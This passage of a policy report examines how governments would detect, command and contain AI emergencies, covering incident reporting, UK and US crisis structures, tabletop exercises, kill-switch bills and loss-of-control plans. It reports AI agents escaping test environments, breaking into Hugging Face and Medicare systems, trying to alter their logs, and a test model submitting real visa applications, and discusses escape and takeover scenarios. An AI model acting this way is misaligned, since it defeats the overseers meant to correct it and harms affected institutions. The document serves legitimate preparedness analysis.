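Whether reports would overwhelm a small office depends on which incidents companies must report. If a company reviewed a billion runs and one in a million broke a rule, it would have 1,000 incidents to report. An office that spent half a day on each would need more than two full-time staff for a year to clear that one company's backlog. OpenAI notified dozens of organisations under criteria that required some effect on an outside party, and an office could handle that many notices. But the same criteria might exclude the alarms that come before a serious attack. For example, when OpenAI's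 staff responded to the alarm of 27 June, they saw a problem inside their own network.

Australia's review also recommends encouraging reports of near misses. A sensible compromise would be a short deadline for reporting break-ins and a monthly list of near misses, which officials could scan for patterns without investigating each one.

The hardest objection is that requiring a company to report what it discovers may discourage it from looking. OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it chose to search old records, and it then faced an angry prime minister, an official review and talk of criminal charges. A competitor that never searched its own logs faced none of this, and it would have nothing to report under a deadline that runs from discovery.

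Australia's review suggests protections for companies that report promptly, modelled on the country's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what agencies can do with information a company shares about a cyberattack. It also suggests an offence for companies whose AI model causes harm that they did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent. The offence could encourage monitoring if courts treated searching the logs as a reasonable step. Without the protections, it could give a company that discovers an incident a stronger reason not to report it.

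Legislators could also set the reporting deadline to run from the first alarm raised by a company's monitoring, even if staff do not yet understand it. On its own, this rule would reward companies for having fewer alarms, so legislators would also have to set minimum standards for monitoring and keeping logs, and give someone outside the company the right to inspect the logs.

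## Who takes charge in a crisis, and what exercises show

When a government learns of an incident, someone has to decide whether it is an emergency and who will run the response. Britain has one procedure for all kinds of emergencies. The United States divides the work among several agencies, and in October 2026 President Trump added a task force on AI led by his intelligence chief.

### Three levels of response in Britain

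*The Amber Book* (2025) is the UK government's manual for crises in which several departments must act together. The Cabinet Office first issued it in 2010 under a different title and substantially rewrote it in April 2025. It applies to all crises, so officials could use it in an AI emergency without first writing a special plan.

The response has three levels. Local emergency services, councils and health bodies deal with most emergencies without ministers. If they need national leadership or support, the lead government department provides it, using its own staff and help from other departments. In the most serious or complicated cases, COBR coordinates the response or leads it from the centre, supported by the COBR Directorate formed in 2025. Officials choose the level based on the event's impact, complexity and context, and the outside scrutiny it attracts.

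The government wants decisions made at the lowest suitable level, because it sees local responders as the foundation of any response. This works well for a flood, because the council knows which streets are under water. An AI agent running on rented servers in three countries has no single location. Local responders would still have to cope with its effects, such as a hospital that has lost its records, but they could do nothing about the cause. They might not know that other hospitals had the same problem.

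The UK government also distinguishes between "rising tide" crises, which give days, weeks or months of notice, and "rapid onset" crises, which give little or none. Its examples of rising tide crises include an outbreak of a new disease abroad and a forecast of severe weather seven days ahead. A cyberattack on the health and care system is an example of a rapid onset crisis.

An AI emergency could be either. If a developer reported that its agents had repeatedly escaped from a test environment, there would be time to prepare, as with the weather forecast. The legal definition of an emergency allows for this because it includes events that may cause serious damage as well as those that already have. But impact is one of the main grounds for moving to a higher level, and an escaped agent may do little visible harm at first. Australian officials rated the Medicare break-in "low" for that reason,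 and a British official could easily rate an escaped agent the same way.

The definition also has a gap. It covers serious damage to human welfare or the environment, but it covers serious damage to national security only "as a result of war or terrorism". An AI agent acting on its own would be neither, so officials would have to show a threat to welfare or the environment. That would be easy if hospitals or payments were failing, but harder if the agent had only copied itself to new machines.

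### Three departments with a claim to lead

Suppose an AI agent spreads through software that both hospitals and banks use. Hospitals cancel operations, card payments fail, and nobody knows how to remove the agent. Three departments would have a good claim to lead.

| Part of the emergency | Likely lead if it happened alone | First aim |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals lose their records | Health department | Keep patients safe and systems running |
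| Payments fail | Treasury, with the Bank of England | Restore payments and prevent panic |
| The agent keeps spreading | Science department, with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre | Find out how the agent works and stop it |

Switching off the shared servers might stop the agent, but it would also take down the hospital systems that still worked. The health department would therefore want to wait, while the science department would want to act before the agent spread further. The science department understands AI best, but it has little experience of running hospitals through an emergency.

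Under the Amber Book, COBR can lead when an emergency is too complicated for one department, and in this case it probably should. The prime minister may chair the meetings, but otherwise the chair is usually the minister whose department leads, so the government would still have to decide which department that is.

COBR can settle a dispute between ministers within hours, but it can't supply a plan if no lead department has written one. The government could name a lead department for AI emergencies now, with a rule for handing over to the centre of government when a second sector is affected. This would cost almost nothing and fit with the Covid-19 Inquiry's call for the Cabinet Office to take charge of emergencies that affect the whole of society.

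The Cabinet Office plans a full review of the Amber Book every five years, and after any novel crisis. Five years is reasonable for the general rules, which should be stable, but the list of who leads on AI needs more frequent revision.

### American plans before October 2026

In an ordinary American disaster, the state's governor leads and asks Washington for help, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency coordinates. For major cyberattacks, a 2016 presidential directive assigned the FBI to pursue the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security to help the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to support both with intelligence. That division of work assumes there is an attacker the FBI can pursue. In the Hugging Face case, the attack came from a safety test at a company that was itself trying to work out what had happened.

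*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the federal government would detect and handle three AI emergencies: a loss of control, a foreign state's theft of a powerful model, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. In the first scenario, an AI system speeds up its developer's research tenfold. A few employees worry that it may soon be able to hack its way out of the company's network, but they do not know whom in the government to call or whether anyone would take them seriously.

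Wasil and colleagues therefore proposed a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with employees of AI companies, and inspectors based inside the companies, as in nuclear power plants. They also wanted an emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, a clear division of duties between agencies, written plans and regular drills. They noted that the government's National Preparedness Report did not mention AI risks. The scenarios were invented and the proposals untested, but the employees' problem proved realistic two years later, when OpenAI sent its warning about the Medicare break-in to a public inbox for security flaws.

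The gaps had changed little by November 2025. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a few companies. The Trump administration had promised better preparation in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, but many of the plan's measures still lacked legal authority, detailed rules or money.

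CNAS wanted CAISI, the government's testing centre, to be the lead agency for AI risks. A working group co-chaired by the White House science office and the National Security Council would prepare contingency plans so officials could act quickly when a danger became clear. For emergencies, CNAS recommended closer links between the agencies that would respond, regular exercises with companies, and a formal review after each incident.

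CNAS supported the administration's wish to avoid heavy regulation. It argued that preparation would protect the industry, because a disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. But a testing centre in the Commerce Department might struggle to direct the Pentagon or the FBI in a crisis, however good its engineers are.

### The Super Intelligence Force

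On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

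The charter gives the Force 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. It must review how the government currently learns of such incidents and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of AI risk. After 120 days, the administration can extend the Force or transfer its work to an agency.

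It had its first case within days. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but in May and August the copy failed to load and the model found the real one online. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

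The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders warned that delay would "not be tolerated". But they announced no penalty for delay, and the first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not discuss new laws or rules.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at that meeting, which started the 120-day period for its report. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The Force also asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and how to control AI models and hold someone accountable for them. Michael got the job of designing a system for companies to report incidents.

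The table's day count starts on 21 July, when OpenAI told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the Force deals with much more than that attack.

| Date | Step | Days since 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Force | 75 |
| 15 October | The Force adopts its charter, and Michael starts on a reporting system | 86 |
| 16 October | Three agencies publish voluntary guidance on incidents | 87 |
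| 12 November | The Force discusses how to get banks, power companies and others to report AI-powered attacks | 114 |
| About 12 February 2027 | The Force's report is due | 206 |

A capability that doubles every four months would grow to about 3.2 times its starting level in 206 days. The report will contain only recommendations, so any new duty to report incidents would come later.

The guidance of 16 October, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), is the most concrete result so far. It comes from the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies protect essential services. It lists ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents, including secure monitoring, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before work resumes, and notifying the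 government.

Its definition of an incident is broader than the one in California's SB 53 and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. An incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and thereby breaks the limits or security measures its operator has set. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins would probably both qualify. The practices are voluntary, so companies can ignore them without breaking the law.

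Michael had reported progress on national standards for reporting incidents by 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also considered how to let infrastructure companies describe attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. The 2015 law that protects businesses when they share information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December.

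The Justice Department has set up its own AI task force. Its memorandum is dated 13 October, but the department didn't announce it until 5 November. The task force will coordinate prosecutions and act as the department's main contact with the Force, according to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a note by the law firm Bracewell. Police and prosecutors seem to have had no part in Australia's response to the Medicare break-in, so a named contact is useful.

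This is fast for a new federal body, and companies now have a clearer idea of what the government expects. But the Force has mostly worked on policy. If an AI agent were shutting down power stations today, it would still be unclear whether Clayton, Homeland Security or the Pentagon was in command. Responsibilities outside government are also unsettled. More than 400 people attended a federal workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, still listed clarifying the duties of developers, deployers and users as future work.

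### Should an intelligence chief be in charge?

An intelligence chief has advantages in this role. One of the three emergencies that Wasil and colleagues studied was the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state, and spies are more likely than engineers to learn who took it and why. Clayton has access to secret information about foreign AI programmes that no company can see. He also coordinates agencies with strong technical staff, including the NSA, and he reports to the president, which would help in a dispute between departments.

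Clayton is also an unusual intelligence chief because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. He has cited how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk as a model for AI. His experience is relevant to dealing with companies that have commercial reasons to withhold important facts. Frances Townsend, formerly George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, supports the Force and argues that it could strengthen national security in an article listed by RealClearPolitics as *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

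The main practical objection is that the Director of National Intelligence has almost nobody to send. His office compiles intelligence and doesn't restore hospital computers, and the 2016 directive gave it only a supporting role in responding to cyberattacks. Power grid and water system operators are used to dealing with CISA, which is not one of the Force's leaders. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted its absence the day after the announcement. A month later, Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that CISA was still not among the leaders and that experts warned the Force could stumble in its work with infrastructure companies without it. CISA did help write the October guidance, so it has a part in the work.

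A second problem is that Clayton would be judging his own policy. Trump has asked him both to keep America ahead in AI and to prepare for its dangers, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". If his analysts concluded that American companies were moving too fast to be safe, he would have to warn the president in a way that counted against his other assignment. Intelligence agencies usually try to keep assessment separate from policy for this reason. A commerce secretary would face a similar conflict, so the problem comes partly from giving both tasks to one person.

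Secrecy could also be an obstacle. Hospitals need a plain warning that they can act on the same day, but agencies may hesitate to give one because they want to protect their sources.

Democrats in Congress have different complaints. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protection or only publicity. Trahan's point is hard to dismiss, because a president can close a task force as easily as he created it.

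An intelligence chief seems a good choice to lead on warning but a poor one to lead the response. The administration could keep Clayton in charge of warning and put Homeland Security in charge of the response once an emergency begins. It would have to decide in advance when the handover happens, or the two would argue about it during the crisis.

### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

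Governments can discover some of these problems through tabletop exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that RAND Europe ran with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in an AI crisis.

The exercises used RAND's "Day After" method, developed in the 1990s to study nuclear proliferation and later applied to cyberwar. Players typically respond to an imagined future crisis, then consider what their government should do now to prepare. RAND has also used the method for more advanced AI, with players acting as senior American officials. In one scenario, they face widespread attacks before they know that AI agents outside human control are responsible. That uncertainty makes it hard to choose a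 response, because a president can threaten a hostile state but not an AI agent.

The European scenario was closer to current events. In the first turn, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly supported and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download. The ministers could pressure the first company, but that would not remove the copies of the second model.

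In all three countries, players struggled to decide when a growing number of attacks became a national crisis. They spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, and afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. They also depended on the developer for information about its own model and had no independent way to check it. The players had no overview of which hospitals, power companies or government systems were most exposed, so they could not decide whom to help first.

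The players found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than general warnings or silence. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis.

### What officials can learn from a game

Simulated crises are good at revealing real gaps in preparation. If 20 senior officials cannot say who has a list of vulnerable hospitals, then either the list doesn't exist or the people who need it don't know about it. Exercises also let officials meet the colleagues they would have to call in a real crisis.

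Exercises are much weaker evidence of how a real crisis would go. The designers chose a state-sponsored model, so the awkward relationship with a "national champion" was bound to come up. They also introduced a downloadable model in the second turn, and the players found that they had lost their leverage. Neither result shows how likely such a situation is. A scenario about a failed software update might have produced quite different priorities.

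The sponsors could also have influenced the results. AISI's job is to test AI models, and one of the conclusions was that governments need independent capacity to test them. The conclusion is sensible and has support from elsewhere, but an organisation without that interest should repeat the exercise.

Nothing is at stake in a game, so players may be quicker or slower to act than real ministers. They may shut down a company's servers more readily because they won't have to answer for the lost business, or debate for longer because no patients are waiting. The players spent an hour arguing about whether there was a crisis. In a real one, officials might settle that in five minutes, or take a week if the evidence arrived slowly and nobody had called a meeting.

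Three exercises are also too few to show that every government would have difficulty agreeing on a threshold. If only 37 per cent of governments had this difficulty, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing it in all three of a random sample, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The results therefore make it likely that the problem is common, but the countries were not a random sample, and all the players faced the same scenario.

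RAND could get stronger evidence by varying one thing at a time. For example, it could give half the groups a written threshold and the other half none, then measure how long each group took to make its first decision. That would test whether thresholds save time. The current evidence that they do is mainly the players' opinion.

Success in an exercise is weaker evidence than failure, because exercises are easier than real crises. Officials have a free day, a prepared briefing and everyone in the same room. If they cannot agree on who is in charge under those conditions, they are unlikely to do so in a real crisis, which may come at night when many of the phones are not working.

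### Reactions to Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, a real event tested how officials react to AI news. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which went on to find thousands of serious software flaws, and limited access to selected organisations. That same week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, reportedly met the heads of large American banks to discuss the model. Finance ministries and central banks in other countries also took up the issue that spring.

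This was much faster than the debate in RAND's exercises would suggest. One likely reason is that finance officials already supervise the banks and know whom to invite. They also didn't have to decide whether there was a crisis, since a meeting would waste only an afternoon if the danger proved to be exaggerated.

Broader action took longer. In June Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI policy, the order told national security agencies to prioritise cyber defence with AI, set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and called for classified tests of AI models. It came 8 to 12 weeks after Anthropic's announcement. In that time, a capability that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. The summary does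 not mention Mythos, so the order may not have been a response to it.

| Measure | Time after the announcement | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting with bank chiefs | Within a week | Banks hear of the danger |
| Executive order | 8 to 12 weeks | Agencies receive instructions |

Neither measure fixed any software. The banks still had to find and patch their weak systems, and the agencies still had to build the clearinghouse. A fair timing of the decision cycle would run until those defences were working, but nobody seems to have recorded when that was.

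The case was also easier than the RAND scenario because Anthropic announced the danger itself and held the model back, so officials were responding to a warning rather than an attack. They could trust that the company wanted to help, and most criminals did not yet have a similar model, whereas in the second turn of the European exercises anyone could download one.

The financial authorities' speed is still encouraging, because it suggests that governments can act within days when the officials in charge know the organisations at risk. The regulators of hospitals and water companies could hold the same kind of meeting without waiting for COBR or the White House to declare an emergency.

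## Legal powers, technical staff and cooperation across borders

Finance officials needed no special powers to call the heads of American banks together in April 2026, because they were only asking the banks to act. Stopping a dangerous model is harder if its developer refuses or if copies are running on other people's machines. A government then needs legal power over whoever can switch the model off, which may be the developer, a cloud company that rents out servers, or the owner of a hacked computer.

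### Orders to the developer

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents, test a model, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If the provider ignores the request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' revenue, so the fine is a serious threat to a company of any size.

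The Commission's procedure suits an investigation better than an emergency. The Commission must evaluate a model and find serious grounds for concern before it can ask for measures against a systemic risk. Companies normally get at least ten working days to reply, although the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. These powers, like the Act's duty to report incidents, do not apply to unreleased models.

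In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would create an emergency power to order AI developers to restrict or shut down their models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to keep the technical means to refuse new requests, block users, reduce a model's computing power, disable single capabilities or shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a developer to use these controls, but the government would not get a switch of its own.

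The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first limit access and suspend the model only if that failed. The company would carry out the order, keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could verify this through audits and inspections.

The bill would allow an order once unintended AI conduct had killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. These thresholds are much lower than the 50 casualties or $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophe. The bill also covers warning signs that have hurt nobody, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding its actions from monitoring. OpenAI's agents had sometimes tried to alter their logs, which might have qualified.

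The bill might still have missed them because it covers only some systems. It applies to a system only if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company both offers it to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. The kind of model that prompted the bill, an unreleased research model, earns nothing, so the secretary could not order anyone to stop it unless a court treated it as part of the same technology as the company's products. The bill would also not cover a small start-up's model, or copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves.

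The penalties are similarly weak against the highest-earning developers. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A model that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, far less than the emergency fine, so its developer would obey. If a model earns more than $7.3 billion a year, the emergency fine is smaller than the revenue lost by shutting it down. Few companies would openly defy such an order, but a rich one could afford a week of fines while it disputed the order.

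Congress has shown little urgency. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari was still asking how many more warnings lawmakers needed before they regulated the industry, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### General emergency laws and cloud providers

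Britain has no law for stopping an AI model, but the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning property and requiring people to perform particular tasks. In principle, ministers could order a British data centre to disconnect a customer within hours.

The Act allows emergency measures only if an emergency has happened or is about to happen, the measure is urgently necessary, and existing laws are too slow or too weak. An AI agent disabling hospitals or banks would meet the first condition, but one only copying itself might not, because the Act's national security clause covers only war and terrorism.

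The government did not use these powers even for COVID-19, relying instead on public health law and a new Act. It reviews the 2004 Act every five years and last reported in 2022, so the next report is due in 2027. That would be a good time to decide whether an AI system acting on its own belongs in the national security clause.

An American president can declare a national emergency and so unlock more than a hundred powers scattered through other laws. Those that look most relevant to AI fit it badly:

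- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions, but the threat must come wholly or largely from abroad. It could help against a thief in another country, not against an accident at a company in California.
- The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. That could secure computing power or engineers' time, but Congress wrote the law to get things made, and its main powers lapse unless Congress renews them.
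- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communications, but only in war or under threat of war, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to the internet.

A court warrant may be more practical. In April 2021 the FBI used one to delete malicious software from hundreds of private servers without asking the owners first. Investigators could try the same thing with copies of an AI agent if they knew what to look for and the machines were in the United States.

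Cloud companies can often act sooner than a court, because their contracts let them suspend customers who break the rules. A call from an official they know may be enough to prompt them. For cases where it is not, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers direct regulated companies to act against a threat to national security. The bill would also bring large data centres under regulation.

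Ministries could write and check draft orders now, leaving blanks for the name of the company and the measure. Suppose the number of copies of an agent doubles every 12 hours. It would grow 16-fold in the two days lawyers might take to draft an order, but by about 12 per cent in the two hours it might take to sign one prepared in advance.

### Can officials be trusted with a kill switch?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the government would be very unlikely to solve a cyber intrusion by immediately using such a law. He thought officials were far more likely to misuse the power or create new problems with it. He also expected companies to do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety.

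The Hugging Face case partly supports him. Nobody in government knew which company to send an order to until after the attack, when OpenAI was already stopping the tests itself. An order could have made a difference after 27 June, when the alarm was raised, but only if someone outside the company had heard about the alarm.

Misuse is a serious possibility. Triggers such as pursuing "a goal its developer never intended" are vague, and an official who disliked what a chatbot told voters might try to stretch their meaning. American presidents have overreached in emergencies before. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no power to do so. If an AI service were taken offline for the two months before an election, a later ruling could not restore that time.

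The Kill Switch bill would give officials no direct access to the company's servers and would require the secretary to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. But all three serve the same president, so none is an independent check. British emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot ban strikes, change the Human Rights Act or create offences that carry more than three months in prison.

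A sensible law would let officials act first and have a judge review the order within days. The order would expire unless the judge confirmed it. The review need not delay the emergency response, and government testers such as CAISI could give the judge their evidence that the model had done what the order claimed. This arrangement would also fit Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible measures, since a company can restore a model's computing power within hours if the alarm was false.

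### Three plans for regaining control

A legal order only helps if someone knows what to do next. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, divides the work into detection, escalation and containment. Under its proposals, governments and developers would agree on a definition of loss of control and on its signs. Developers would write and practise rules for passing warnings upwards, and prepare fast ways to contain a model. Governments would protect employees who report dangers, track large computing resources and consider compulsory reporting. AI security institutes would help coordinate the response across industries and countries.

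Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over an AI should set off an emergency response. They also warn that containment may fail if the AI has gained substantial resources before anyone notices.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) found that definitions of loss of control over AI conflict. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any system that works beyond its intended scope, while other definitions require that nobody has a clear way to regain control. A government that used the bill's definition would have to respond to emergencies very often, while one that used the narrower definition might wait until it was too late.

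Apollo proposes a scale based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The line between the first two follows the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare would both be deviations, so a minister could treat them as serious warnings without declaring an emergency.

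Stix and colleagues focus mainly on limiting the damage beforehand. They recommend checking where an organisation uses an AI system, what tools the system can reach, and what it is permitted to do with them. An agent that books hospital appointments, for example, needs access to the calendar but does not need to install software. Organisations can apply these limits without knowing whether a model is likely to misbehave, but thousands of them would have to maintain the limits while under pressure to give their agents more freedom. Apollo also calls for broad emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

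Gruetzemacher (2026) gives the most detailed plan for what happens after an escape in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He distinguishes accidents, such as many trading agents driving each other into a spiral, from AI systems working against the people trying to stop them. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. For adversarial systems, he recommends that responders escalate deliberately, because the system may adapt to each measure.

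He describes three levels of severity. At the lowest, responders isolate particular systems or use other AI models against the escaped one. At the middle level, they shut down parts of the network and deny the AI computing power, with help from other countries. At the highest, they shut down power supplies and factories and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

After containing the threat, responders have to remove it before they restore services. If they reconnect the network while dormant copies remain on a few machines, the incident can start again. The table lists Gruetzemacher's steps and how far a government could get with each if the developer refused to help.

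| Step | Main task | Without the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notice that a model is acting outside control | Possible once a victim sees the effects |
| Verification | Establish that an AI is responsible, and which one | Difficult, since the developer has the fullest logs |
| Containment on the developer's servers | Suspend the model or its access | Requires a legal order or control of the building's power and network |
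| Containment elsewhere | Cut off rented or hacked machines | Possible through cloud and network companies, if officials can identify the machines |
| Neutralisation | Find and remove remaining copies | Difficult without knowing how the model behaves |
| Recovery | Restore hospitals, banks and networks | Mostly possible |

The two difficult steps both require knowledge that a court cannot quickly force an unwilling company to provide. A government could obtain some of it in advance by requiring developers to give an AI security institute a technical description of each advanced model, including how to recognise its traffic.

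Nobody has tested any of the three plans in a real loss of control. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection, verification or international politics. That makes his highest level hard to use, because ministers would have to be almost certain of the facts before they cut off a country's electricity. A 2025 RAND analysis that he cites considered global measures, including an internet shutdown and an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Such measures could themselves kill many people.

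His cheaper proposals are more convincing. Circuit breakers, backup power and food reserves would help in other disasters too, and a minister is more likely to approve a shutdown if hospitals can keep running during it. He also argues that strong defences would deter an AI system from trying to take control. This assumes that the system would weigh its chances much as a hostile state would, and there is little evidence for that assumption.

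### Finding specialists within days

All the plans assume that the government has people who can read a model's logs and judge whether a shutdown worked. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025) concludes that the US government has too few. It has some capable teams, but many are small and overstretched. Most specialists work in companies, universities and non-profits.

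The federal government typically takes months to hire technical staff, which is too slow for a crisis in which days matter. Outsiders may also need a security clearance before they can read secret evidence. O'Brien and colleagues describe seven crises that could happen within two to five years, including AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and a defence system whose failure sets off a military escalation. Each would require a different mix of skills.

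Three existing routes could bring outsiders in. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, other governments and some non-profits. Agencies can also appoint temporary experts and consultants, or use an exception known as Schedule A to avoid the usual competition for a post. O'Brien and colleagues judge that none of them works at the speed and scale a crisis would demand. They make six proposals:

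- Agencies should list the AI security specialists they already employ.
- A National AI Reserve Corps should keep a pool of outside experts who already have clearances.
- Agencies should sign "zero-hour" contracts in advance, so that a company or institute can start work as soon as they call.
- Congress should make it easier to borrow people from private companies.
- Agencies should speed up clearances and apply consistent standards that depend on the risk.
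- Agencies should train their recruiters to assess technical candidates.

The reserve corps would save the most time, because its members would complete their clearance and paperwork before a crisis. It would need more members than an emergency requires. If an emergency required 40 specialists, half the reservists were available, and a fifth of those had a conflict of interest, the corps would need 100 members.

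Conflicts of interest could easily be common. The people who know most about a company's model usually work there or own its shares, and in a crisis the company needs them too. Experts from a rival would understand the technology, but they might learn the company's secrets or have a reason to prefer a long shutdown. One way round this is to have the company's engineers do the work while reservists from universities and non-profits check it.

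Britain is in a somewhat better position because AISI already employs specialists who test the latest models. COBR can also call on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which gathers outside scientists at short notice. But that group gives advice, and an AI emergency would also require people to spend several nights removing software from machines.

### China's four stages

China has a single law for emergencies of every kind. The Emergency Response Law of 2007, revised in 2024, divides emergency management into prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Officials grade natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies at four levels of severity, and more senior authorities take over as the level rises. Warnings have four colours, from blue to red.

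The government has begun to extend this system to AI. A national emergency plan published in February 2025 names AI among the risks that officials must prepare for. That April, Xi Jinping called for a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance on how companies that run generative AI services should handle security incidents. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, whereas California allows 15 days for most AI incidents.

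The Chinese government could also make a developer obey more easily than a Western government could, since it can close an online service without a long legal dispute. But its system depends on local officials reporting bad news to their superiors. In Wuhan, police reprimanded a doctor in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new disease, and the public learned too late how easily it spread. A company or city government that expects punishment for an AI accident has the same reason to hide it, whatever the reporting deadline.

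### The US–China channel

An AI agent that escapes in one country can cause damage in another within minutes. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks on the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Americans as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese as promising it "in November 2026".

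China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade consultations in September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side, but neither runs an office that would detect an AI incident.

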